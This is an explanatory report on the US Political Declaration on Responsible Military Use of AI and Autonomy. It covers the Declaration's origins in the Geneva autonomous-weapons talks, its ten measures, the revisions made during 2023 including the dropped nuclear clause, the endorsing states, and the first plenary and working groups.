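# The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

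## What is the Declaration, and why did the United States launch it?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a short, non-binding statement of how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States published it on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague and reissued it in November 2023 in a version that other states had agreed to. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

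The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance released the first version, as DefenseScoop reported in *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary also titled *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, credit the text to civilian and military staff at both the State Department and the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), together with allies and partners. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Defense Department adviser on autonomous weapons policy, worked on the text. Chris Jenks is a law professor and adviser to the US Army.

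The Declaration is political, meaning that a government that endorses it makes a public promise about its conduct without taking on a legal duty. An endorsing state that skips the testing it promised does not break international law by doing so, though other governments may complain. The Declaration creates no inspectorate or court to hear such complaints. Every state must follow the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, whether or not it endorses the Declaration, and Steene and Jenks stress that endorsement neither adds to those obligations nor alters them. An endorsing state undertakes to have its armed forces adopt the measures, to make its commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about what it has done, though each government judges for itself what is appropriate.

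### The dispute in Geneva

Until 2023, governments negotiating over military AI talked almost entirely about weapons. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Informal meetings began in 2014, and in 2016 the treaty's members set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The group drafted 11 non-binding guiding principles, which the members endorsed in 2019, but its talks then stalled. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey in the *American Journal of International Law*, the participants could not agree on how to define these weapons or on whether to aim for a treaty or guidance.

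A clear majority of states wanted a treaty. But the group works by consensus, so a single state could block one, and the United States was one of several opponents. It held that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, like any other weapons, and that states lack guidance on applying it. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021. In May 2023, together with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it proposed "draft articles" that set out what current law requires of anyone using such weapons, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants. The group adopted neither these nor the rival proposals, and settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions.

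If existing law is enough, a state may build any autonomous weapon that it can use lawfully, but supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some of these weapons outright. Military rivalry also matters. In *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Sterling (2023) reported for Reuters that the United States and other powerful countries had resisted legal limits for fear of falling behind their rivals.

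Meanwhile, some treaty supporters were looking for a way around the consensus rule. They could hold a separate conference of willing states, as states had done to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or use the UN General Assembly, where states had drafted the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A week after the summit in The Hague, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding instrument, and in July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude one by 2026. The United States therefore had reason to propose an alternative. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), the analyst Shannon Bugos traced the motive for the Declaration directly to the Geneva deliberations and the support there for a ban. Her organisation wanted treaty negotiations to start,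 so this is a critic's reading, but the sequence of events fits it.

### The American documents behind the text

The United States did not have to invent much for the Declaration, because the Pentagon had been writing rules of this kind for itself for years. Its 2018 AI strategy introduced the idea of "responsible AI" to military policy. An advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board, then spent 15 months working out ethical principles, and the Pentagon adopted five of them in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them under one-word names:

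- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
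- Governable: the department designs AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

All five appear in the February text of the Declaration, several almost word for word, as shown by the list of guidelines in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The main change is that "states" replaces "the department".

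In June 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for putting the principles into practice, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Steene and Jenks quote its explanation of "appropriate care", a phrase also used in the Declaration. Under that explanation, staff should consider the risks of an AI project from the outset and reduce them, while still developing AI "at the pace the Department needs". The Pentagon meant these rules to help it field AI, not to hold AI back.

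Directive 3000.09 is older and much more detailed. The Pentagon first issued this policy on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and updated it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the launch in The Hague. An official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", in an account on the website of DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme. The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Instead, very senior officials must review proposals for such weapons twice.

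The first review comes before formal development. The weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also be designed to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or seek further input from the operator. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. The second review comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Plans are no longer enough at this stage, so the reviewers look for results from realistic tests, adequate training for operators, a way of monitoring the weapon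 in service and a full legal review.

Many weapons never go through this procedure. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders also could not tell how often the reviews took place. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review under the 2012 version. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The United States was about to recommend that other governments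 adopt a form of oversight that the public had not seen it use. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 version within 90 days.

The Declaration combines these sources. The directive covers only weapons and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. The five principles cover both combat and non-combat uses of AI but do not mention senior officials. Under the Declaration, senior officials should oversee all "high-consequence applications" of military AI, whether or not they are weapons. This provision is broader than the directive but far vaguer about who reviews what and when. The February text also included a provision on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which had no counterpart in either Pentagon document.

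In October 2021, NATO adopted Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence, which *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes as substantially similar to the Pentagon's. All 30 NATO members at the time agreed to them. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* calls them the first multinational policy framework on responsible AI. So when American diplomats sought wider support in 2023, they could count on a sizeable group of governments that had already accepted very similar language.

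### The launch in The Hague

The United States chose to launch the Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the summit with South Korea as co-host, and some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The summit grew out of the Geneva dispute over autonomous weapons. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces it to a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked its government to work on a treaty regulating these weapons. Two non-binding documents came out of the summit.

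Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, presented the Declaration on the second day. She described the American approach to military AI as "responsible speed", meaning that the United States wanted the benefits of AI but had to pursue them safely and with respect for the law of war. Pentagon leaders had gone further in 2020, arguing that caution would itself bring an advantage. When the Pentagon adopted the five principles, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the first nation to master AI would prevail on future battlefields, and that the nation that successfully applied AI principles would lead in AI for many years.

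Jenkins invited all states to join the declaration, as Reuters reported in *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military*. She said the United States would keep seeking comments from other governments. The declaration was still only a US document, and no other government publicly endorsed it until November.

Readers often confuse the Declaration with the summit's Call to Action, which the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the same day. Fifty-seven governments (first reported as "more than 60") accepted the Call to Action. They included the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited after its invasion of Ukraine. India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel took part in the summit but did not sign.

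The REAIM (2023) Call to Action has 25 points and addresses companies, universities and international organisations as well as states. Most of the points recognise a problem or encourage more discussion. For example, the signatories accept that adopting AI too late may put a military at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. The Call to Action also invites states to develop their own national frameworks, but gives little indication of what to put in them. By contrast, the Declaration's twelve guidelines address only states and describe particular practices, such as legal reviews, testing and training. Just Security judged the Declaration more specific and ambitious, and noted that neither document refers to the other.

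A government could therefore accept either document without the other, and China's signature on the Call to Action did not commit it to anything in the Declaration. Sterling reported that China's representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should not seek "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and should work through the United Nations. The Declaration was an American initiative outside the UN, so his remarks did not suggest support for it.

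### Why all military AI, and why only governments

The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a term that Steene and Jenks insist covers more than weapons. It also includes payroll, recruitment and promotion, intelligence processing, and decision support systems, which analyse data and advise a human decision-maker. The United States officially justified this breadth on the grounds that norms should apply regardless of a system's function or the scale of its possible effects.

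There is a good argument for covering more than autonomous weapons. Suppose software proposes targets and an officer approves each one. The weapon that then fires is not autonomous, because a human selected the target, so the case falls outside the scope of the Geneva talks. But faulty data, or an officer who trusts the software too readily, could still get civilians killed. A text about autonomous weapons alone would miss this case, along with most of what armed forces do with AI.

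The Declaration's breadth also suited the American position in Geneva. Governments can discuss good practice for all military AI without first defining autonomous weapons or deciding whether to ban them. The wider debate was already moving this way, and a few weeks after the summit Opinio Juris' *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain* (2023) described it as gradually expanding from autonomous weapons towards responsible AI. Campaigners for a treaty saw the Declaration as a diversion, and an official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such groups, accused Washington of trying to undermine their effort. The United States kept submitting proposals in Geneva after the launch, and the November text promises that the endorsers' work will not prejudice discussions elsewhere. Both facts show that Washington had not abandoned the Geneva talks, but they do not really answer the worry that a non-binding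 alternative makes a treaty easier to put off.

The simplest explanation for limiting membership to states is that only governments can carry out the measures, such as ordering legal reviews of missiles. The U.S. State Department (2023) also presented the Declaration as the foundation for a continuing dialogue among states, with shared best practices, exchanges between experts and help for states with less capacity. Officials probably speak more freely about how they test military systems when companies and campaigners are absent, though this is an inference from the design, not a reason that Washington gave. Restricting the dialogue to endorsing states also meant that every participant would already have accepted the basic text, so states that wanted a treaty instead could not use a consensus rule to hold up the work, as they could in Geneva.

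## What does the text ask of states, and how did it change during 2023?

The November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long. After a paragraph of general statements about lawful and accountable use, it lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" implement. It then lists six commitments that endorsing states "will" carry out, and ends with definitions.

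### The definitions

The November text defines AI as a machine's ability to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions and generating recommendations. The definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so it can cover hand-written rules as well as systems that learn from data. An AI application might guide a physical machine such as a drone, or stay "purely in the digital realm". The text defines autonomy as "a spectrum" that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation.

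The measures cover autonomy only where AI provides it. They do not cover a simple landmine, which acts without human intervention once armed but contains no AI. The endorsing states acknowledge that people interpret AI and autonomy in different ways, and they adopt these definitions only for the Declaration. They do not define an autonomous weapon.

### The ten measures

Measures A, B and C concern law and senior oversight. Under A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles, so a foreign minister's endorsement is not enough. Under B, they should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI in line with their obligations under international law. Steene and Jenks treat legal reviews as one option, alongside training in the law of armed conflict and procedures for reporting violations. States should also consider how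 AI could improve the protection of civilians, which the commentary takes to mean protection beyond what the law requires.

Measure C calls on senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The commentary gives the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example and points out that the measure does not mention use. An official could therefore approve a system before it enters service but have no say in how commanders use it afterwards.

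Under Measure E, "relevant personnel" should exercise appropriate care. Steene and Jenks explain that the word "relevant" is there because different staff develop, field and use a system. Under Measure G, anyone who uses military AI or approves its use should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations without questioning them.

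The other five measures cover design, testing and safeguards:

- D: states should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias.
- F: relevant defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.
- H: each capability should have explicit, well-defined uses.
- I: states should test each capability for those uses throughout its life, and check that systems which keep learning in service have not lost critical safety features.
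- J: states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch a system off.

Measure D refers to "unintended" bias because armed forces want some kinds of bias. Steene and Jenks give the example of promotion software that favours air defence specialists or people with language skills. They defend the word "minimize" by arguing that nobody could eliminate unintended bias completely. They say measure F gives nobody outside a state's own defence establishment a right to see anything. Their example for measure J is an autonomous safeguard, a space rocket's AI that monitors the flight and triggers self-destruction faster than a human controller could.

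"Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures. In their comments on testing and safeguards, Steene and Jenks read it as a sliding scale, with more rigorous tests and stricter safeguards for systems whose failure could do more harm. This is sensible, since a payroll program does not need the same tests as a missile. But each government decides where a system belongs on the scale, and the text sets no minimum. The commentary is also only the reading of two Americans, although one of them worked on the text.

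Endorsing states make six commitments: to implement the measures, inform the public, support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking among themselves, promote and refine the measures, and engage other countries. They may also add measures to the list of ten.

### A hypothetical case: software that proposes targets

Suppose an army buys a decision support system that combines drone video with intercepted phone signals and ranks buildings that enemy commanders may be using. An analyst checks each proposed target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

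Under measure A, the army would adopt the principles, perhaps in a standing order. Under measure B, its lawyers might review the software before it enters service. A government that reviews only weapons could argue that this software is not a weapon, and rely on training its officers in the law instead. Under the same measure, the government should also consider whether the software could help protect civilians, for example by flagging hospitals near a proposed target, but it may reject the idea. Measure C applies if the government regards choosing targets as a high-consequence application. It could hardly do otherwise, though the text doesn't list such applications. The government decides which officials are senior enough to oversee the software and how closely they must do so.

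The training data could bias the software. If the developers used footage from one region, the software might mistake ordinary behaviour elsewhere, such as many men visiting one house, for signs of a command post. Measure D calls for steps to minimise such errors but sets no acceptable level. Under measure F, the army's own auditors should be able to examine the training data. If a private company built the software, the army would need to secure that access in the contract. Journalists, allied governments and people living near the targets would get no access.

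If the army defines the intended use as finding command posts in open country, Measures H and I call for software designed for that purpose and tested under those conditions. Moving it to a crowded city would call for a new definition and new tests. But the army writes the definition and could have made it broader from the start. The measures set no maximum error rate. If the software keeps learning from the analysts' decisions, the army should also monitor it, because an analyst who approves bad proposals too readily would train it to make more of them.

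Under measures E and G, the analyst and the commander should take care and know what the software tends to get wrong. The text does not set a length of training or limit how many proposals an analyst may approve in an hour, so a government could run a good course on automation bias and still give its analysts only seconds per target. Measure J might lead the army to install an alert for sudden jumps in the number of proposals and a way to take the system offline.

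If the army then removes the analyst and the commander's approval, and sends the software's choices straight to armed drones, it turns an advisory tool into an autonomous weapon system. The government should still take the legal steps, arrange senior oversight and test the system for its new use, and humanitarian law still applies. But none of the ten measures forbids the change, because none requires a human to approve each use of force. The closest provision is a statement in the opening paragraph about using AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A commander who orders the drones into action and answers for the results could arguably satisfy that.

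### How the February and November texts differ

The February text listed twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems reprinted. Ten of them became measures A to J in the revised text, most with new wording. The revision moved the practice on continued discussion to the commitments and dropped the one on nuclear weapons.

| Subject | February text | November text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles (A) | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | Armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" | Mixed: a common standard, but no duty to publish |
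| Law (B) | "Effective steps" so that AI "will only be used" lawfully | "Appropriate steps" so that AI "will be used" lawfully; states also consider protecting civilians | Weaker, with a mild addition |
| Senior oversight (C) | Covers "all" high-consequence capabilities | Drops "all"; adds "effectively and appropriately" | Slightly weaker |
| Bias (D) | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" | Slightly stronger |
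| Care (E) | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Omits human judgment | Weaker |
| Auditing (F) | "Auditable" methods and data | "Transparent to and auditable by" relevant defence personnel | Stronger inside the ministry, closed to outsiders |
| Training (G) | Understanding and informed judgment | Adds automation bias | Stronger |
| Defined uses (H) | Explicit and well-defined | Same wording | None |
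| Testing (I) | Self-learning systems need a monitoring process | Monitoring is one example of a suitable process | Little change |
| Safeguards (J) | Systems have the ability to detect problems and a way to switch them off | These abilities are examples of "appropriate safeguards" | Weaker |

The change from "effective" to "appropriate" in measure B matters more than the loss of "only". One can judge a step's effectiveness by its results, but a government can call almost any step appropriate. The law forbids unlawful uses whether or not the text says "only".

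Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, judged in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that every change to the wording apart from the nuclear one was either an improvement or "exceedingly minor". He was right about automation bias, but he may have read too much into "proactive", which he welcomed as a sign that states should fix bias before it shows. The quotations in Steene and Jenks show that "deliberate" came from the Pentagon's principles and "proactive" from NATO's, so the allies may just have preferred their own vocabulary.

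Depp's overall verdict is too generous, and he does not mention two changes made between the February and November texts. The February text borrowed the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, where it is the central requirement for autonomous weapons. The November text drops the phrase and calls only for appropriate care, an omission that Steene and Jenks do not explain. The off switch also went from a design requirement to an example.

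He also wrote, mistakenly, that the new version "completely abandoned" the promise to keep discussing the practices and promoting them to others. The November text commits endorsing states to "pursue continued discussions" and to engage the rest of the international community. The promise of discussion became firmer, since February's "should" is now "will". But the new version dropped a sentence saying that the discussions should cover exports of military AI. This was a real loss, because a government that sells targeting software affects how its customers fight.

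MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* summarised the February text as asking states to implement the practices, commit to them publicly, support similar efforts and promote the practices abroad. This summary doesn't mention releasing information about implementation, so that commitment seems to have been added in November. It partly makes up for the removal of the duty to publish principles.

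The opening paragraph that the U.S. Department of State published in February referred only to humanitarian law in armed conflict. The November version is broader, requiring all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law, which also matters in peacetime. But it is less demanding about when states implement the measures, which is now "at relevant stages" of a system's life rather than throughout it.

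In the definition of AI, "generating recommendations" replaced "taking action", which DefenseScoop had quoted at the launch. The new wording makes it clearer that the definition covers advisory software. It does not exclude systems that act, because the next lines mention AI that guides physical machines.

### The deleted clause on nuclear weapons

Under the February text, states should keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a cardinal proposal. It cited the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of an American strike was a false alarm and delayed reporting it. The clause applied to cases like Petrov's because "informing" a decision includes providing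 the warnings and intelligence that leaders rely on. States could still use AI for these tasks as long as people stayed involved.

The wording came from a paper that the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). Bonnie Jenkins, who had presented the Declaration in The Hague, was still promoting the clause during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2023. In VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*, she urged even countries without nuclear weapons to adopt it, saying wider acceptance would make it "a real norm for all countries".

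By mid-November she was explaining its removal. In remarks quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), she said that many governments had welcomed the assurance, but that the subject needed "much more discussion" and the United States did not want it to become "a stumbling block". She did not say who had objected. According to Depp, many of the signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants to abolish these weapons may feel that a rule about who decides to use them implies that their use can be acceptable.

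Depp regretted the clause's removal because he considers nuclear command among the most consequential uses of AI and thought the clause would have kept signatories from taking needless risks. But he conceded that the removal would hardly change American policy, since the United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

That concession supports the case for the trade. The only nuclear-armed states to endorse the Declaration were the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and all three had made the same promise in 2022. Keeping the clause would have bound no additional nuclear power, and it might have reduced the number of endorsements for ten measures that apply to every armed force. But Jenkins's own argument about building a norm is a reason against the trade, and so is the outcome of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul less than a year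 later, in September 2024. The summit adopted a Blueprint for Action that repeated the 2022 wording, and Su and colleagues report that more than 60 countries endorsed it, including Pakistan. Many governments therefore found the wording acceptable, perhaps because it was now in a summit document rather than an American one.

China took part in the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, as Fortune reported in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Su and colleagues note that two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both stressed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their position is narrower than the deleted clause because it doesn't cover the information leaders use to make that decision.

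The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* covers the norm of human control over nuclear weapons use up to July 2026. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both to inform these decisions and to execute them. Russia, China, India and Pakistan have made statements in favour of human control, in varying terms. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

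States that agreed on the principle still disagreed over a resolution at the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications that demanded human control and oversight until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had written the 2022 wording, voted against the draft in the committee, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea.

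The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's hostility to global governance of AI, but this does not explain the British and French votes. The resolution also describes disarmament and the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. If Depp is right about the 2023 objections, this language would have made human control easier for states without nuclear weapons to support, and may have made the text harder for nuclear powers to accept. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed limits on AI tools in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting human control into practice.

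## Who endorsed it, and what have the endorsing states done together?

As late as October 2023, no government other than the United States had publicly endorsed the February text. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that this limited support led the United States to revise it. The revised November text had 46 endorsing states at its launch.

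### Counting the endorsers

The published totals differ slightly, mainly because some include the United States and others do not. According to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*, Vice President Kamala Harris at first put the number at 31 nations. Steene and Jenks give 32 for 1 November 2023, so Harris was probably not counting her own country. The State Department's 13 November launch announcement, also titled *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, named 45 states besides the United States, or 46 in all. A Pentagon article on the website of the Air Force Reserve's 315th Airlift Wing gave 47 later that month.

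In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said 51 states had endorsed the declaration, "including the United States" (DefenseScoop, *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration*, 2024). In mid-March a State Department official told Breaking Defense that 53 countries had joined, apparently also counting the United States. Later that month, Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* counted 53 other nations, or 54 with the United States. The law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) also gives 54.

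Palayer and Bruun count 58 endorsing states at the end of December 2024. The United States' submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Artificial Intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, gives the same total for March 2025. Neither source makes clear whether the 58 include the United States, but they probably do, since the totals for early 2024 did. The March 2025 figure is the latest official one, and there is no public sign of a new endorsement or a withdrawal since.

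### Who joined and who stayed out

The November 2023 announcement named the 46 states that had endorsed the Declaration by then. They included 29 of NATO's 31 members at the time, all except Norway and Poland. The other 17 included Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore; several European states outside the alliance, such as Austria and Ireland; and four African states (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco). No Latin American government was on the list. In Costa Rica that February, many governments in the region had called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

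By March 2024 the official list had grown to 53 countries, with newcomers including Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) used archived web pages to identify other newcomers, including Ethiopia, Israel and Panama. American officials often said the endorsers were not just the "usual suspects". This was only partly true, because NATO members made up almost two thirds of the original group, though none of the six newcomers named here belongs to the alliance.

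If the 58 endorsing states include the United States, twelve joined after the launch, and press reports name only six of them. Norway, Poland, Pakistan and the Philippines may be among the other six. Norway and Poland probably did not object to the content, since both had accepted very similar principles in NATO in 2021.

Israel had not endorsed the declaration by March 2024, according to The Blaze, but had done so by late October. It had not signed the first REAIM document, the Call to Action in The Hague, and Palayer and Bruun report that it also declined to join the second, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul. Israel endorsed the declaration after the clause on nuclear weapons had been removed, becoming the fourth nuclear-armed endorser alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and France. It already had a decision support system called Gospel, which helps designate targets for strikes.

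By March 2024, most Arab and Muslim-majority states had not joined, and neither had China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or India. None of those five countries is known to have joined since. China was willing to sign some Western texts on AI, including the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on general AI safety that it signed in November 2023. The US Declaration differed in being both American and about military use. India also stayed out of the Call to Action and the Blueprint, which suggests that its reluctance had little to do with who wrote the text.

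Governments had different reasons to join. Paul Robards, the chief data integration officer at Australia's defence department, told DefenseScoop that Australia signed as part of its commitment to building trust with partners and allies. He linked the decision to AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and to making the partners' AI systems work together. For a state with little military AI, endorsement imposed almost no burden and brought access to American expertise.

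Some governments that endorsed the Declaration have also sought stronger rules. In September 2025, 42 states told the Geneva talks that they were ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument on autonomous weapons, without specifying whether it should be legally binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a SIPRI survey (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), lists the 42. At least 20 of them had endorsed the Declaration, including Austria, France, Germany and New Zealand. This is some evidence against the campaigners' fear that the Declaration would draw support away from a treaty, although those governments might have pushed harder without it.

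### The first plenary

The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland in College Park, outside Washington. Akin counts 161 participants from 60 countries. According to Breaking Defense, 46 of the countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, and the other 14 attended as observers. Eight of the 54 endorsers therefore did not attend.

The delegates were military officers and civilians, and some of the civilians came from science and technology agencies rather than foreign ministries. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the preparations were useful in themselves, because each government had to decide whom to send and which agencies to involve. The agenda included unmanned weapons, generative AI, maintenance and personnel management. Poorer countries could learn about the risks before they invested in military AI.

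The plenary was held in private, so most of what the public knows about it comes from American officials, who had good reason to call it a success. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state whose bureau handled arms control, told Breaking Defense that the aim was to let governments discuss their difficulties and questions with one another. She contrasted this with REAIM, which includes activists, and with the United Nations, which brings together all countries on all issues.

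Much of the agenda drew on the Pentagon's own experience, but Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, denied that the United States wanted to impose its standards. She said the country could learn from others, citing Ukraine's use of AI and autonomy in war.

The Pentagon mainly showed delegates its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online resource that guides officials in applying AI ethics and safety principles. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office had launched the toolkit in 2023 as part of an effort to make such tools public and, in some cases, open-source. Matthew Kuan Johnson, its chief architect, demonstrated it and answered questions. Days later he told an industry panel that the task was to turn general principles into processes, benchmarks, tests and metrics, "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles".

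Endorsing states needed help such as a shared toolkit because the Declaration sets no minimum standards. A toolkit could give officials in different countries common questions to ask and common ways to record the answers. In October 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said that allies, other US agencies and technology companies were using the Pentagon's AI guidelines and toolkits. In the remarks DefenseScoop quoted, she did not say which allies were using them or what those allies had changed as a result.

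The United States wanted the plenary to become annual, with other endorsing states as hosts. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops, exchanges and wargames, then report to the next plenary, which would record the lessons and set the agenda for the coming year.

### Three working groups

To keep work going until 2025, the endorsing states set up three working groups and divided the measures among them. Breaking Defense described the arrangement:

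| Group | Leads | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses (H), testing (I), safeguards (J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Care (E), auditing (F), training (G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal steps (B), senior oversight (C), bias (D) |

This division does not include Measure A, under which armed forces adopt the principles. Each government has to carry out that measure at home anyway.

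Mortelmans said the United States chose the assurance group because it had a "comparative advantage" in the technical subjects. Stewart argued that defining what a system is for, which looks like the most basic of these subjects, is easy to get wrong. She pointed to lawyers who had used ChatGPT to write briefs and cited invented cases. A military that uses a system for a task the system cannot do reliably could make a much worse mistake.

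Austria's leadership of the group on law and senior oversight is more surprising, because Austria wanted to go well beyond the Declaration. It has sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and in April 2024, a month after the plenary, it hosted a conference on regulating them that drew representatives of 144 countries. Austria had no co-lead at first. The United States, whose Directive 3000.09 contains one of the most detailed procedures for senior review, led a different group.

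Palayer and Bruun say that the groups were to promote the measures by holding technical exchanges, sharing best practices and developing technical standards. The endorsing states' best-documented joint activity is a side event at the United Nations on 29 October 2024, "Delivering Concrete Solutions". According to the UN's description of the 72-minute recording, the event would show how these states were "putting principles into action" through expert exchanges and capacity-building. The description lists no finished product.

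No report, technical standard or common guidance from any of the three groups appears to be public. They may have shared drafts among themselves, since the process was designed to be confidential. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the assurance group agreed on how to test a system that keeps learning, or whether any army changed its training because of the accountability group. The endorsing states had promised to release "appropriate information" about how they implemented the measures, and the groups' work would have been an obvious thing to release first.

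### What happened after January 2025

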